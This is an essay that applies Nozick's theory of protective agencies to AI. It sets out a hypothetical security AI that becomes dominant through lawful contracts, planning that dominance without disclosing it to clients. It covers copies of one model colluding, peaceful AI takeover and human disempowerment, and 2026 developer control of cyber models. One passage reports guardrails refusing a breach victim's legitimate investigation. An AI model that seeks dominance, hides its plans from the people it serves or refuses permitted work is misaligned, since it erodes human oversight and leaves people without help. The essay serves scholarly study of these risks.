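As in Nozick's theory, these rights only forbid things. Bajgar and Horenovsky left positive rights, such as a right to education, to the state. They also limited the proposal to civilian uses, excluding military and security work. A protective agency does security work, and it would create a special difficulty for them because, if it also judges disputes, it may become the system of adjudication that is supposed to determine its own limits.

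D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI can follow moral rules and still be dangerous. His main example starts from the common view that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them. Every new person will suffer some harm, so an AI with this view might conclude that people should stop having children. If its rules cover only its own conduct, it presumably would not kill anyone to prevent births. But it could persuade a small group of leaders, or lawfully acquire much of what civilisation needs to survive and refuse to sell it at prices people can afford.

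D'Alessandro comes closest to Nozick's story when he discusses buying up vital resources. He cites Nozick as a source of libertarian deontology and worries about monopolists under such a theory, but doesn't discuss protective agencies. A protector may be harder to recognise as a threat than someone who hoards resources, because a protector grows by giving people something they want.

D'Alessandro also explains why it is hard to add absolute prohibitions to an AI's rules. Almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that had to avoid all such acts could do almost nothing. If it may act whenever the chance is below some threshold, the threshold will be arbitrary, and the AI will not be able to tell from the rule which of two forbidden acts is worse when it has to choose. An AI that guards computer networks would face this problem daily, since it will sometimes block a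 hospital's traffic by mistake.

Present training methods may not produce strict constraints. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that safety training only changes how likely a model is to behave in various ways, without giving it fixed boundaries. If she is right, an AI that never breaks its constraints is an idealisation, much like Nozick's agencies that always try to respect Locke's law of nature. The idealisation is still useful because, if even this AI could gain state-like power, making AIs obey the same constraints more reliably would not prevent that outcome.

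### One city, contract by contract

In this hypothetical case, a city has 1,000 firms, and online theft and sabotage are common. An AI defends the firms' networks, monitors their systems to identify attackers, and arbitrates their disputes. It never uses force, steals or commits fraud. Because it has no body, using force would mostly mean entering or disabling someone's computers without permission.

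How far it can go depends on how its designers word the constraint. A consent-only constraint forbids it to touch anyone's person, property or systems unless that person agrees. A compensate-afterwards constraint lets it do so without asking, as long as it then makes up for the loss. (These are the lawyers' property and liability rules, applied to a machine.)

Fifty firms never sign up. One of them, a shipping company called Marlow's, traces attacks by a crude method and disables the machines it blames, some of which belong to innocent clients of the AI.

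| Stage | Act | Constraint tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual protection | Ten firms pool their records of attacks, and the AI analyses them | Both | Allowed, because all ten agreed |
| Hired protection | 200 firms pay the AI to guard and monitor their systems | Both | Allowed, because it turns strangers away only from its clients' own networks |
| A court | Clients agree to accept its rulings and leave deposits, from which it pays the winners | Both | Allowed, because clients agreed to the deductions |
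| A closed network | Clients agree that once 900 firms have signed, they will refuse connections from all the others | Both | Allowed, because nobody has a right to connect |
| Dominance | The 900th firm signs, the network closes, 50 more firms join and the last rival shuts down | Both | Allowed, because customers may choose their protector |
| The ban | The AI enters Marlow's computers and disables the tools it uses to strike back | Consent-only | Forbidden, so the AI stops here |
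| The ban | The AI does the same | Compensate-afterwards | Allowed, if it compensates Marlow's |
| Compensation | The AI sells Marlow's protection at a price it can afford | Compensate-afterwards | Required, if the ban leaves Marlow's at a disadvantage |

Under either constraint, the AI may block Marlow's at the edge of a client's network, since the network belongs to the client. If it needs consent for anything further, it can offer to protect Marlow's for free if Marlow's gives up its tools, but Marlow's may refuse. An AI under this constraint therefore never becomes an ultraminimal state. If it only has to compensate Marlow's afterwards, an AI with the same goals and clients can go through every stage of Nozick's argument.

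Designers might prefer to let the AI use force to defend its clients, as Nozick's constraints do. This could permit the ban again, even though it seems only slightly looser than requiring consent. If clients have a right not to be punished by careless methods, then disabling Marlow's tools counts as defending them, and the AI decides which methods are careless. To rule out the ban, the designers would have to let the AI defend clients only against attacks already under way and only within the clients' own systems.

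The strictest constraint is not the best one for everybody. An AI that imposes no ban owes no compensation, so it is free to let thieves rob a firm that cannot afford a policy. Under the looser constraint, that firm might have received protection as compensation for the ban.

### How much power the AI has when it stops

The AI gives up very little by stopping before the ban. If every pair of firms is equally likely to quarrel, about 90% of disputes are between two clients, who have already accepted the AI's rulings. Another 9.5% are between a client and an independent, and fewer than 0.3% are between two independents. The ban would extend the AI's control only to disputes between clients and independents, and the AI's defences already keep out many independents who try to retaliate.

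The AI can also punish its clients severely without force. Suppose a firm would earn 100 a year by trading equally with all 999 others. With the network closed, a client trades with 949 other clients and earns 95. An expelled client can trade only with the 50 independents and earns 5. A client acting alone will therefore obey any order that costs it less than 90 a year.

If 500 clients left together and kept trading with one another and the independents, each would earn 55. They would be better off leaving once the AI's fees and orders cost them more than 40 a year. But they would have to organise their departure while the AI was monitoring their systems, and it could lawfully offer better terms to any firm that agreed to stay.

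The AI also has power over people who never signed a contract with it. Suppose its monitoring wrongly identifies Ines, a bookkeeper, as a likely thief. Her employer dismisses her, and none of the other 949 clients will hire her. Each firm has a right to refuse her, and the AI's honest mistake is not fraud. If its contracts allow only clients to appeal, she cannot ask it to review the evidence.

None of this proves that the firms are less powerful overall. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if AIs gain power, it still has to be shown that people lose it, and that writers on AI have comparatively neglected this step. A firm that no longer fears theft can do many things it could not do before, but it is much less able to resist the AI when they disagree.

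### Copies instead of rivals

Childs and Mack doubted that agencies with a common court would become one body. Copies of a single AI might do so more easily. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human experts need years of training and nobody can copy them, but anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of an AI system. Six security companies in the city might therefore all use the same model.

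Whether the copies act as one agent depends on their goals. If each copy works for its own company's profit, they may compete hard even though they are alike. If they all want the fewest successful attacks in the city, they have little reason to undercut one another. Caplan thought agencies would struggle to boycott an honest competitor because each would want the others to bear the cost. Copies with a common goal do not have this problem. Even copies with conflicting goals might collude more easily than human managers, because each can guess what the others will do from what it would do itself.

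Matthew Barnett (a writer on AI, not the legal scholar Randy Barnett) doubts that AIs will form a single bloc. In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), which examines when an AI would have reason to seize power, he argued that AIs have no strong motive to unite against people, and that a future war would more likely set one mixed group of AIs and people against another. This is plausible for AIs with different developers and owners, but less so for copies of one model that do the same job under the same instructions.

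Copies also make it unclear whose conduct a constraint covers. D'Alessandro thinks an AI might regard a duplicate as itself, or as a separate agent it is responsible for, as a parent may be for a child. If it regards its duplicates as strangers, a rule against the AI's own use of force may not stop it from letting an unconstrained copy disable Marlow's tools. The rule would also have to cover copies and any people or programs the AI hires.

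Customers who fear a dominant agency might again ask for a contract that splits it in two once it grows too large. The split would achieve little if both halves ran the same model with the same goal. The law would first need a way to tell AI agents apart, which is the subject of *How to Count AIs* (2026). The paper proposes a kind of company called an A-corp and considers the objection that such companies would hasten people's loss of power to AIs. It answers in part that some forms of disempowerment will need political remedies.

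### When the AI foresees the result

Nobody in Nozick's story sets out to found a state, but an AI that plans years ahead could foresee its dominance when it signed the first ten firms, and it might want it. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) summarises the usual reason for expecting an AI to want dominance, which is that it can pursue almost any goal better with more resources.

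If the AI plans the outcome, the outcome no longer has an invisible-hand explanation. The contracts remain permissible on Nozick's view, since he did not count dominance as a wrong. But his prediction becomes easier to believe, because this AI can work to bring customers in, whereas Nozick had to argue that they would drift towards one agency. It can sign the best-connected firms first and charge them less than its costs. While it has only 200 clients, it can also include the clause about closing the network, since the clause then seems unlikely ever to matter.

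The AI's foresight also makes its clients' consent less informed. A ban on fraud stops the AI from lying about its plans but may not require it to disclose them. The first ten firms agree to share records of attacks without knowing that they are helping create the city's only effective court. The AI's designers could require it to tell every customer where it expects the contracts to lead. Many customers would probably sign anyway, as Nozick expected even wary anarchists to do.

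Designers could instead forbid the AI to seek dominance, but people can lose control even if no AI seeks it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen as firms and governments replace people with cheaper machines to keep up with competitors. Their account resembles Nozick's invisible-hand explanations, though it ends with people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state. A limit on the AI's market share would work whether or not the AI intended to dominate, but to obey it, the AI would have to turn away firms that wanted protection.

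### Customers with less to offer

Nozick's agency has to treat its clients tolerably well because it needs their fees and needs some of them to work as guards. Kulveit and colleagues think governments and markets serve people for similar reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of all spending, and workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century. States need citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines take over this work, governments can fund themselves by taxing AI profits and have much less reason to listen to their citizens.

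In a thread that Jan Kulveit began in 2025 (*Jan Kulveit's Shortform*), one participant thought that soldiers mattered far more than workers. The participant argued that the powerful had always needed labour but usually treated labourers badly, and began to treat ordinary people better only when firearms made large armies worthwhile. AI weapons, in this view, will end that. Kulveit replied that one kind of power can be used to gain another, since a state that lives on rents can hire mercenaries to control its population.

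The AI in the city needs no guards, and its clients are firms. If those firms stop needing employees, residents lose their wages and can no longer put pressure on anyone by striking. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. People might remain comfortable while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero, or they might become unable to afford basic goods because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome would violate the negative rights Nozick defends.

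The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many others predict. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) argues that even if AIs become better than people at every task, an AI's time may be so valuable that it will pay people to do the less important ones. Suppose an hour of computing can produce chip designs worth $1,000 or process ten insurance claims. Each claim the AI processes uses time worth $100, so it makes sense to pay a person $50 to process it instead.

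This works only while computing is scarce. If anyone can buy another hour of it for $2, a machine can process a claim for 20 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for the same work. People could still find jobs at some wage, but they might not be able to live on it. Residents' bargaining power therefore depends heavily on the cost of running one more copy of the AI.

### Whether lawful gains in power are harmless

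Salib and Goldstein worry mainly about violent conflict between people and AIs. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it if their goals differ. The AI then has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable the other even though both would prefer peace. A treaty would not help, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. Giving AIs a right not to be switched off arbitrarily would not help either, because people cannot credibly promise to respect it as AIs become more capable.

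They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. Humans and AIs would then both gain more from many small peaceful exchanges than from defeating each other, and AIs with property would have something to lose if they broke the law. They argue that where these rights make any difference, the expected effect is good, despite the worry that AIs would use contracts to gain power and become more dangerous.

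That is a reasonable answer if the AI might otherwise attack people. The AI in the city never attacks anyone, so these rights cannot make it more peaceful, though they would let it own its business and keep the profits. The safety argument for giving AIs such rights is therefore weakest for the AIs that behave best. The same limitation applies to Assadi's argument, in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that AIs with property would come to rely on our system of property. A dominant AI would rely on it too, and would have good reason to oppose changes to it.

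Matthew Barnett is willing to accept that AIs may end up with most of the power. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argued on practical grounds that AIs with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people. A month later, in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he argued that we should not deny freedom to a sophisticated mind just because it is artificial. He compared humanity's possible future to the fate of landed aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution, many of whom stayed rich while their class lost its dominance. In Kulveit's thread, he said he objects far less to AIs gaining power through legal rights and voluntary trade than to their seizing it by violent or unlawful means.

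Kulveit had begun the thread by attacking a post from Barnett's company, Mechanize, as a clever justification for work that would make human labour worthless. He also quoted a 2023 comment in which Barnett had called a fairly similar future "very bad". Barnett replied that some of his views had changed, but that mainly he had failed to distinguish peaceful from violent disempowerment.

Another participant asked what would happen if AIs lawfully bought up farmland and many people could no longer provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, whether AIs or humans caused it. He thought this unlikely, because automation would create so much wealth that people could live on investments, welfare, gifts, or jobs in which customers prefer a human. So Barnett does not think that lawful steps make every result acceptable. He accepts a peaceful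 transfer of power largely because he predicts that people will be well off afterwards, and someone who doubts that prediction has little reason to share his attitude.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, wrote that his "alarm at nonviolent takeover persists". He imagined AIs that gain power peacefully, decide that humans use too many resources, reduce humans' rights by legitimate means, and then cull them to a small population in something like a nature reserve. The AI in the city could not cull people without violating its constraints, but it could still price them out of food and land.

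Barnett answered with a thought experiment about robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do but are made of silicon. He saw no reason to worry if they lawfully became richer than everyone else. Cotton-Barratt agreed that such robots should be free to gain wealth, but thought that people who create powerful beings have a special responsibility for how they turn out. If an oracle said that a nursery of babies would one day have enormous influence, we should take more care than usual over their upbringing.

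Barnett's example is a good reply to anyone who objects to AIs simply because they are not biological, but it does not answer the city's residents, who would have the same complaint about a human firm that they could neither resist nor dismiss. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a reader objected that "lawful and peaceful" does not mean "voluntary". For example, nobody has violated the rights of the 901st firm to sign, but it must join or lose nearly all its trade.

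*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could still switch off a dangerous AI if AIs had legal rights, because courts already balance conflicting rights and due process can allow a shutdown. The AI in the city would be a difficult case for a court, since it has broken no rule. Switching it off would also leave 950 firms without their defences or anyone to settle their disputes.

### One powerful AI or several

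Thompson's economic model assumes an AI that doesn't care about people but wants something they produce, such as zinc. If people can credibly threaten to punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish, it chooses between taking everything now and taking a smaller amount every year.

With several equally strong AIs, each controlling its own area, people can move some of their production from one to another. They cannot do this if there is only one AI, or if several collude. In both situations, an AI holds back from taking everything if

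*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

*S* is what the AI gains by taking everything once, *s* is what it gains in each year after that, and *T* is what it gains each year if it holds back instead. *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value it places today on a unit it will receive next year. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI holds back when *δ* is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects powerful AIs to be patient enough because they do not grow old.

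| | Several rival AIs | One AI, or several that collude |
|---|---|---|
| Patient AI that may steal | Takes part of what people produce, and they stay | Taxes people but leaves them a reason to produce |
| Impatient AI that may steal | Takes everything once, then people move production to a rival that takes less | Takes everything, year after year |
| AI that may only trade | Charges close to its costs | Charges as much as customers will bear |

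The bottom row is not in Thompson's model, but applies the same comparison to an AI like the one in the city.

Thompson concludes that people do worse under a single AI than under several. The model clearly supports this only if the AI is impatient, because people can then escape to a rival. A patient AI takes *T* whether or not it has rivals, and the model does not require *T* to be lower when it does. Competition may well lower *T*, as it did among the castles in the laboratory experiment.

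These results also depend on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything, and argues that people could still protect themselves by producing almost nothing until it paid them in advance. That threat fails if machines can make the same goods for less. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, assumes that people will remain worth employing for less important tasks. He also suggests that people might pay an AI to stop if it needs nothing from them but harms them as a side effect, though this assumes they still have something to pay with.

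Allowing an AI only to trade does not guarantee the best outcome if it is the sole seller of protection, because it can set its own price. In Thompson's model, where people prefer trade, the AI buys zinc at a market price. Suppose a policy costs the AI in the city 2 a year to supply. If several rivals offered equally good protection and let their clients trade freely with one another, the price would stay near 2. A reader of Barnett's essay on autonomy made a similar point about wages, doubting that AIs working for money would earn more than it costs to keep them running. The owner of a closed network does not face that competition, so it can charge up to 90 if firms can leave only one at a time, or about 40 if half of them can leave together.

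The AI would probably charge less than 90, because a firm that keeps only 5 of the 95 it earns has little reason to invest. Thompson expects a patient AI to tax people moderately for the same reason, and adds that it might promise to limit what it takes so that people will produce more. An AI that never breaks a contract could make that promise more believably than one that steals. The first 200 firms would be wise to ask for it before they sign, because otherwise the fee could be about as high as the tax.

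## An AI developer as protector in a world that has states

Nozick's agency arises where there is no government and gets its right to punish from its clients. An AI company starts out inside a state, whose citizens have mostly lost the legal right to punish and so cannot transfer it to the company. But they can still hire guards, buy locks and pay someone to look for security flaws in their software.

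A developer that sells such services could lawfully end up guarding nearly every network in a country and, if its customers agree, arbitrating most of their disputes. Competition authorities might slow it down by blocking mergers and punishing some uses of market power, but growing large by selling a better product is generally legal.

Existing law prevents the developer from enforcing the ban. If it broke into a stranger's computers to disable his tools, as the AI under the looser constraint did to the shipping company Marlow's, it would commit a crime in most countries, however careless the stranger was. So a developer could become something like a dominant protective agency through sales alone, but it could not become an ultraminimal state unless a government gave it permission or became too weak to stop it.

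Cybersecurity is the best place to look for the early stages, because two developers already decide who may use some of the strongest tools for attack and defence.

### Who may use the strongest models

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It decided not to sell the model to the public. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), launched on 7 April, eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to defend their systems. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

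In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

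By October Anthropic had replaced this hand-picked list with an application process and published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and members of Project Glasswing move into the highest.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
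| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must document its employer's security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show evidence of its own skill. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

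OpenAI began a similar programme in February 2026 and widened it on 14 April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its philosophy was different. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

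Automated checks make access depend less on whom a company likes, but someone still writes the criteria. Even after a customer has been given access, OpenAI's terms for participants let it suspend or end that access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary for safety, security or its own business.

What defenders can do with a developer's models can depend heavily on the access the developer approves. In August OpenAI split its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Blue gives defenders a general model with fewer guardrails, and Red adds models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. The specially trained model completed 95% of them, while the general model completed 1.5% with its usual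 guardrails and 2% under Blue access.

### How far this resembles Nozick's agency

Nozick's agency wants as many clients as it can get, but these developers turn away some paying customers because anyone who can use a model to find vulnerabilities in his own software can also use it to find them in everyone else's. A guard who protects one client does not usually endanger the neighbours.

The vetting therefore looks more like an agency deciding which independents have reliable methods than one choosing whom to protect. Applicants have to prove that they are careful, much as Nozick thought people could demand proof before anyone punished them. But Nozick's agency stops an unapproved independent from acting, while a security team that Anthropic rejects may keep working with its other tools and apply again after seven days. Because Anthropic doesn't forbid the team to do anything, it owes the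 team no compensation, even on Nozick's principle.

The developers have more control over other protectors. A security firm with access to Anthropic's programme may not use it for clients until Anthropic has approved the specific service. As of October, the firm could not get approval for any product that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI's terms also forbid participants to share or sell the capabilities without written consent. If most security firms came to depend on these models, the two developers could decide what kinds of protection other companies could sell, without forbidding anything that the law would otherwise protect.

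This is still far from ruling. Neither programme judges disputes between customers, and neither company has police, prisons or soldiers. If a customer refuses to pay, the company has to sue in a state's court.

### Bans as private enforcement

A developer can, however, exclude people from its services. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period it received 398,000 appeals, about one for every 29 bans, and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine or ten appeals.

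The successful appeals show that the procedure wrongly shut out tens of thousands of account holders, at least by the company's own later judgement. This doesn't mean that a tenth of all the bans were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and many of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead. Nobody outside the company can tell from these totals how many innocent people gave up.

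The company writes the rules, detects violations and imposes the penalty. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that its own Safeguards team also handles the appeals. The company is therefore judging its own case, a problem Locke would have recognised. Nozick would have been less troubled, because a ban withdraws a service the user had a right to only under a contract he agreed to. Locking Carla in a barn, by contrast, takes away a freedom she had before anybody made an agreement.

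That distinction is convincing when an account is merely convenient and there are alternatives. It is less convincing if a person needs the account to do their job and every other supplier either shares the list of banned users or relies on the same model. The bookkeeper Ines, whom the city's AI wrongly marked as a thief, was also harmed without force.

States already limit this private justice. Anthropic publishes reports on its complaint handling because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them for some features of its Claude.ai service. Anthropic can close accounts, but only the authorities can make arrests, and it passes on evidence of some crimes instead of dealing with them alone. In the same six months, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material.

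### How long a lead lasts

Control over access gives a developer power only while customers cannot get something as good elsewhere. Their main alternative, apart from another large developer, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its makers cannot later withdraw it or watch how people use it.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured this gap in the summer of 2026. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on an imitation company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most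 of 2025. A long run on the imitation network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open Chinese model.

Other measurements in 2026 produced similar results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The research group Epoch AI tested the model's successor, GLM-5.3, and put the gap at six to seven months on 16 October, in its series *Open-weight models*. The two groups used different tests, so these results don't show that the gap had widened since the summer.

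A head start of half a year can be very valuable, because the value of protection depends on how strong the other side is. Some commentators still think that gaps this small make restricted access pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren 2026) argues that open models are now so close to the frontier that nobody can keep these abilities in safe hands. That is right about the long run. In June, Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

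Suppose a new generation of models can find 1,000 flaws in a typical firm's software, and attackers get an equally good open model six months later. A firm with early access that repairs 150 flaws a month has 100 left when attackers get the open model, while a firm without access still has all 1,000. Attackers who can choose between them will target the second firm, so the first gains partly at the second's expense. Six months later there may be a newer generation, and the firm without access starts behind again.

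These invented numbers overstate the early user's advantage. Anthropic reported in June that flaws were now being found faster than people could verify, disclose and repair them. If the first firm can repair only 30 flaws a month, it still has 820 left when the attackers catch up, and its head start helps it much less.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. As well-equipped firms publish fixes faster, updating late becomes more dangerous for everyone else.

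An open model can also help someone whom the leading developers have turned away. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, suffered a breach in 2026 that involved OpenAI's own models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that guardrails on American frontier models blocked the company's attempts to investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The refusals presumably came from filters that could not tell a victim from an attacker, so nobody need have acted in bad faith. This is still a bad result for a system of protection, because a firm harmed by one supplier's product could not get help from that supplier or its closest competitors, even though a model some months behind the frontier was good enough for the work.

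No single developer holds the lead, either. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell restricted cyber models, but we can't tell from their published scores which is better, because each company ran the main security test in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* on different tasks. The price of a million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) fell from $25 for Mythos Preview, after its free period, to $8 for Mythos 5.2. Falling costs may explain much of the drop, but the lower price hardly suggests that Anthropic can charge whatever it likes.

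A firm can come to dominate a market without the state's help, but a government could accidentally make this easier for a leading AI developer. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models as they caught up. There are good reasons to regulate them, since anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. But such a rule would also remove a source of competition that the leading developers can't remove themselves.

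### When a government orders a developer to stop

One way to tell whether a company or a state has final authority is to see which gives way when they disagree. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for the general public that blocks many security requests. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. The company switched both models off for all customers.

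It did so while objecting strongly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. After reviewing the technique, it thought the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

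Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Two weeks later the government let some access to Mythos resume (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

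One could read this as a government doing its job. Officials feared that a widely sold product could help people attack hospitals and banks, and they stopped its sale while they investigated. On this reading, they acted like the agency that holds Dan off until it has checked his evidence, and an 18-day delay is small next to the possible harm. Nozick would say that if the model turned out to be safe, the company was owed compensation for the delay.

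A less friendly reading is that the state shut down a lawful business on evidence it would not put in writing, then let the business reopen once it promised to cooperate more. Anthropic objected, in effect, to the procedure. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statute, through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Unlike someone facing punishment in Nozick's state of nature, Anthropic could not refuse to comply until it was satisfied with the procedure, and it obeyed within hours.

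On both readings, the state was stronger than the company in June 2026, and the company never suggested otherwise. The episode is less informative about a case where a country's hospitals and banks could not run safely for 18 days without the company's models. The government would have the same legal power, but using it would do the country much more harm.

### Terms that bind the state as a customer

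The developers also tell governments what they may do. OpenAI has a separate programme for government defenders. Its terms forbid offensive operations, sabotage and unauthorised access to systems, even though a state's intelligence service might be legally entitled to do some of these things.

Someone who puts democratic control first may see a supplier's refusal to help as a private company limiting a state's use of force. Voters have no way to remove a supplier that refuses to help defend an ally, as they could a government that attacks the wrong country's networks. From the company's side, it is only a seller declining to take part. The government can buy from someone else or build its own model, and penalising the company for its terms would treat a refusal to sell as an offence.

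The company has the better case under Nozick's theory, because nobody has a right to its help. The practical effect of its refusal depends on what other suppliers the government has. A term in the company's contract barely limits a government with three comparable suppliers, but if the company is the only adequate one, the term works almost like a law, even though no legislature passed it.

A statute that let governments block dangerous models, as Anthropic says it wants, would settle who makes the final decision on releasing a model. But it would not help a bank, a rival security firm or a government department that the developer had decided not to serve, since a protector's power over them comes from refusing to sell. Helping them would require a law that made a dominant developer serve every qualified customer on published terms, as some countries require of electricity companies. An anarchist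 would object to both laws, and Nozick would certainly have objected to the one that compels a sale.

### Outgrowing everyone without conquest

A developer might obey every order from its government and still become too strong for the government to restrain. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility for countries, asking whether the leader in AI could come to produce nearly everything in the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. This is close to Nozick's question on a larger scale.

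Its main argument concerns the shape of growth. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But if machines can do all the work, a larger output buys more machines, which produce still more, so the growth rate itself may rise with the size of the economy. Forethought uses the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. The bottom of the fraction shrinks faster for the economy that started larger.

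If two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and do not trade with each other, the formula gives the larger one infinite output at a finite date. No real economy can reach that point, but the larger bloc's share rises well before then. It has about 67% of the total halfway to that date, 86% nine-tenths of the way there, and 98% at 99% of the way. The larger bloc gains this share without anyone taking anything from the smaller one, whose output never shrinks.

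For this to happen, a country has to meet several conditions:

- It (or its trading bloc) must have more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise this to about 70%, if AI did for America what the industrial revolution did for Britain.
- It must accept a temporary loss from trading less, since no country makes everything it needs.
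- It must stop others from copying its technology, and hold together while doing so.

Forethought finds the condition about copying the hardest to meet. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of any model they can buy, and they can take apart any robot. Much of the physical production would also happen abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* was less worried about leaks, because once AIs do all the research, no human would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thought even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

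Forethought considers it less likely that a single company could do this, but still "strikingly plausible". A company would face harsher versions of the same conditions, since it starts with a tiny share of world output and has to sell to others to grow, which spreads its technology. If it competes with other AI companies, its customers may keep most of the gains. If it is the only AI company, it can charge monopoly prices and might gradually buy up the factories as well.

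A company is also subject to a government. Forethought notes that a country need not fear that half its economy will break away and outgrow the other half, because its government could stop that. A company trying to outgrow its own country would be such a breakaway. Anthropic's quick obedience in June suggests that a government could still stop one if it noticed in time and was willing to accept the losses.

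For now, the open-weight gap counts against the whole scenario, because a developer cannot easily outgrow rivals that match its released models within months. But the gap covers only released models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August because it had reached critical hacking abilities in testing. Holding back a dangerous model is prudent, but it also means that only the developer can use it.

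### Signs of a single effective judge

A developer could hold a *de facto* monopoly in some domain without declaring it, so there may be no date on which it takes power. People would have to watch for changes in what others can do without the developer's agreement.

A developer's dominance is easiest to observe in what happens to those it refuses. Hugging Face found another model after it was refused. If security teams that lost access to one developer's models regularly failed to find an adequate substitute, and were breached more often as a result, that developer's decisions would have become final in practice. Researchers could track this by following rejected applicants as well as by measuring the gap between models.

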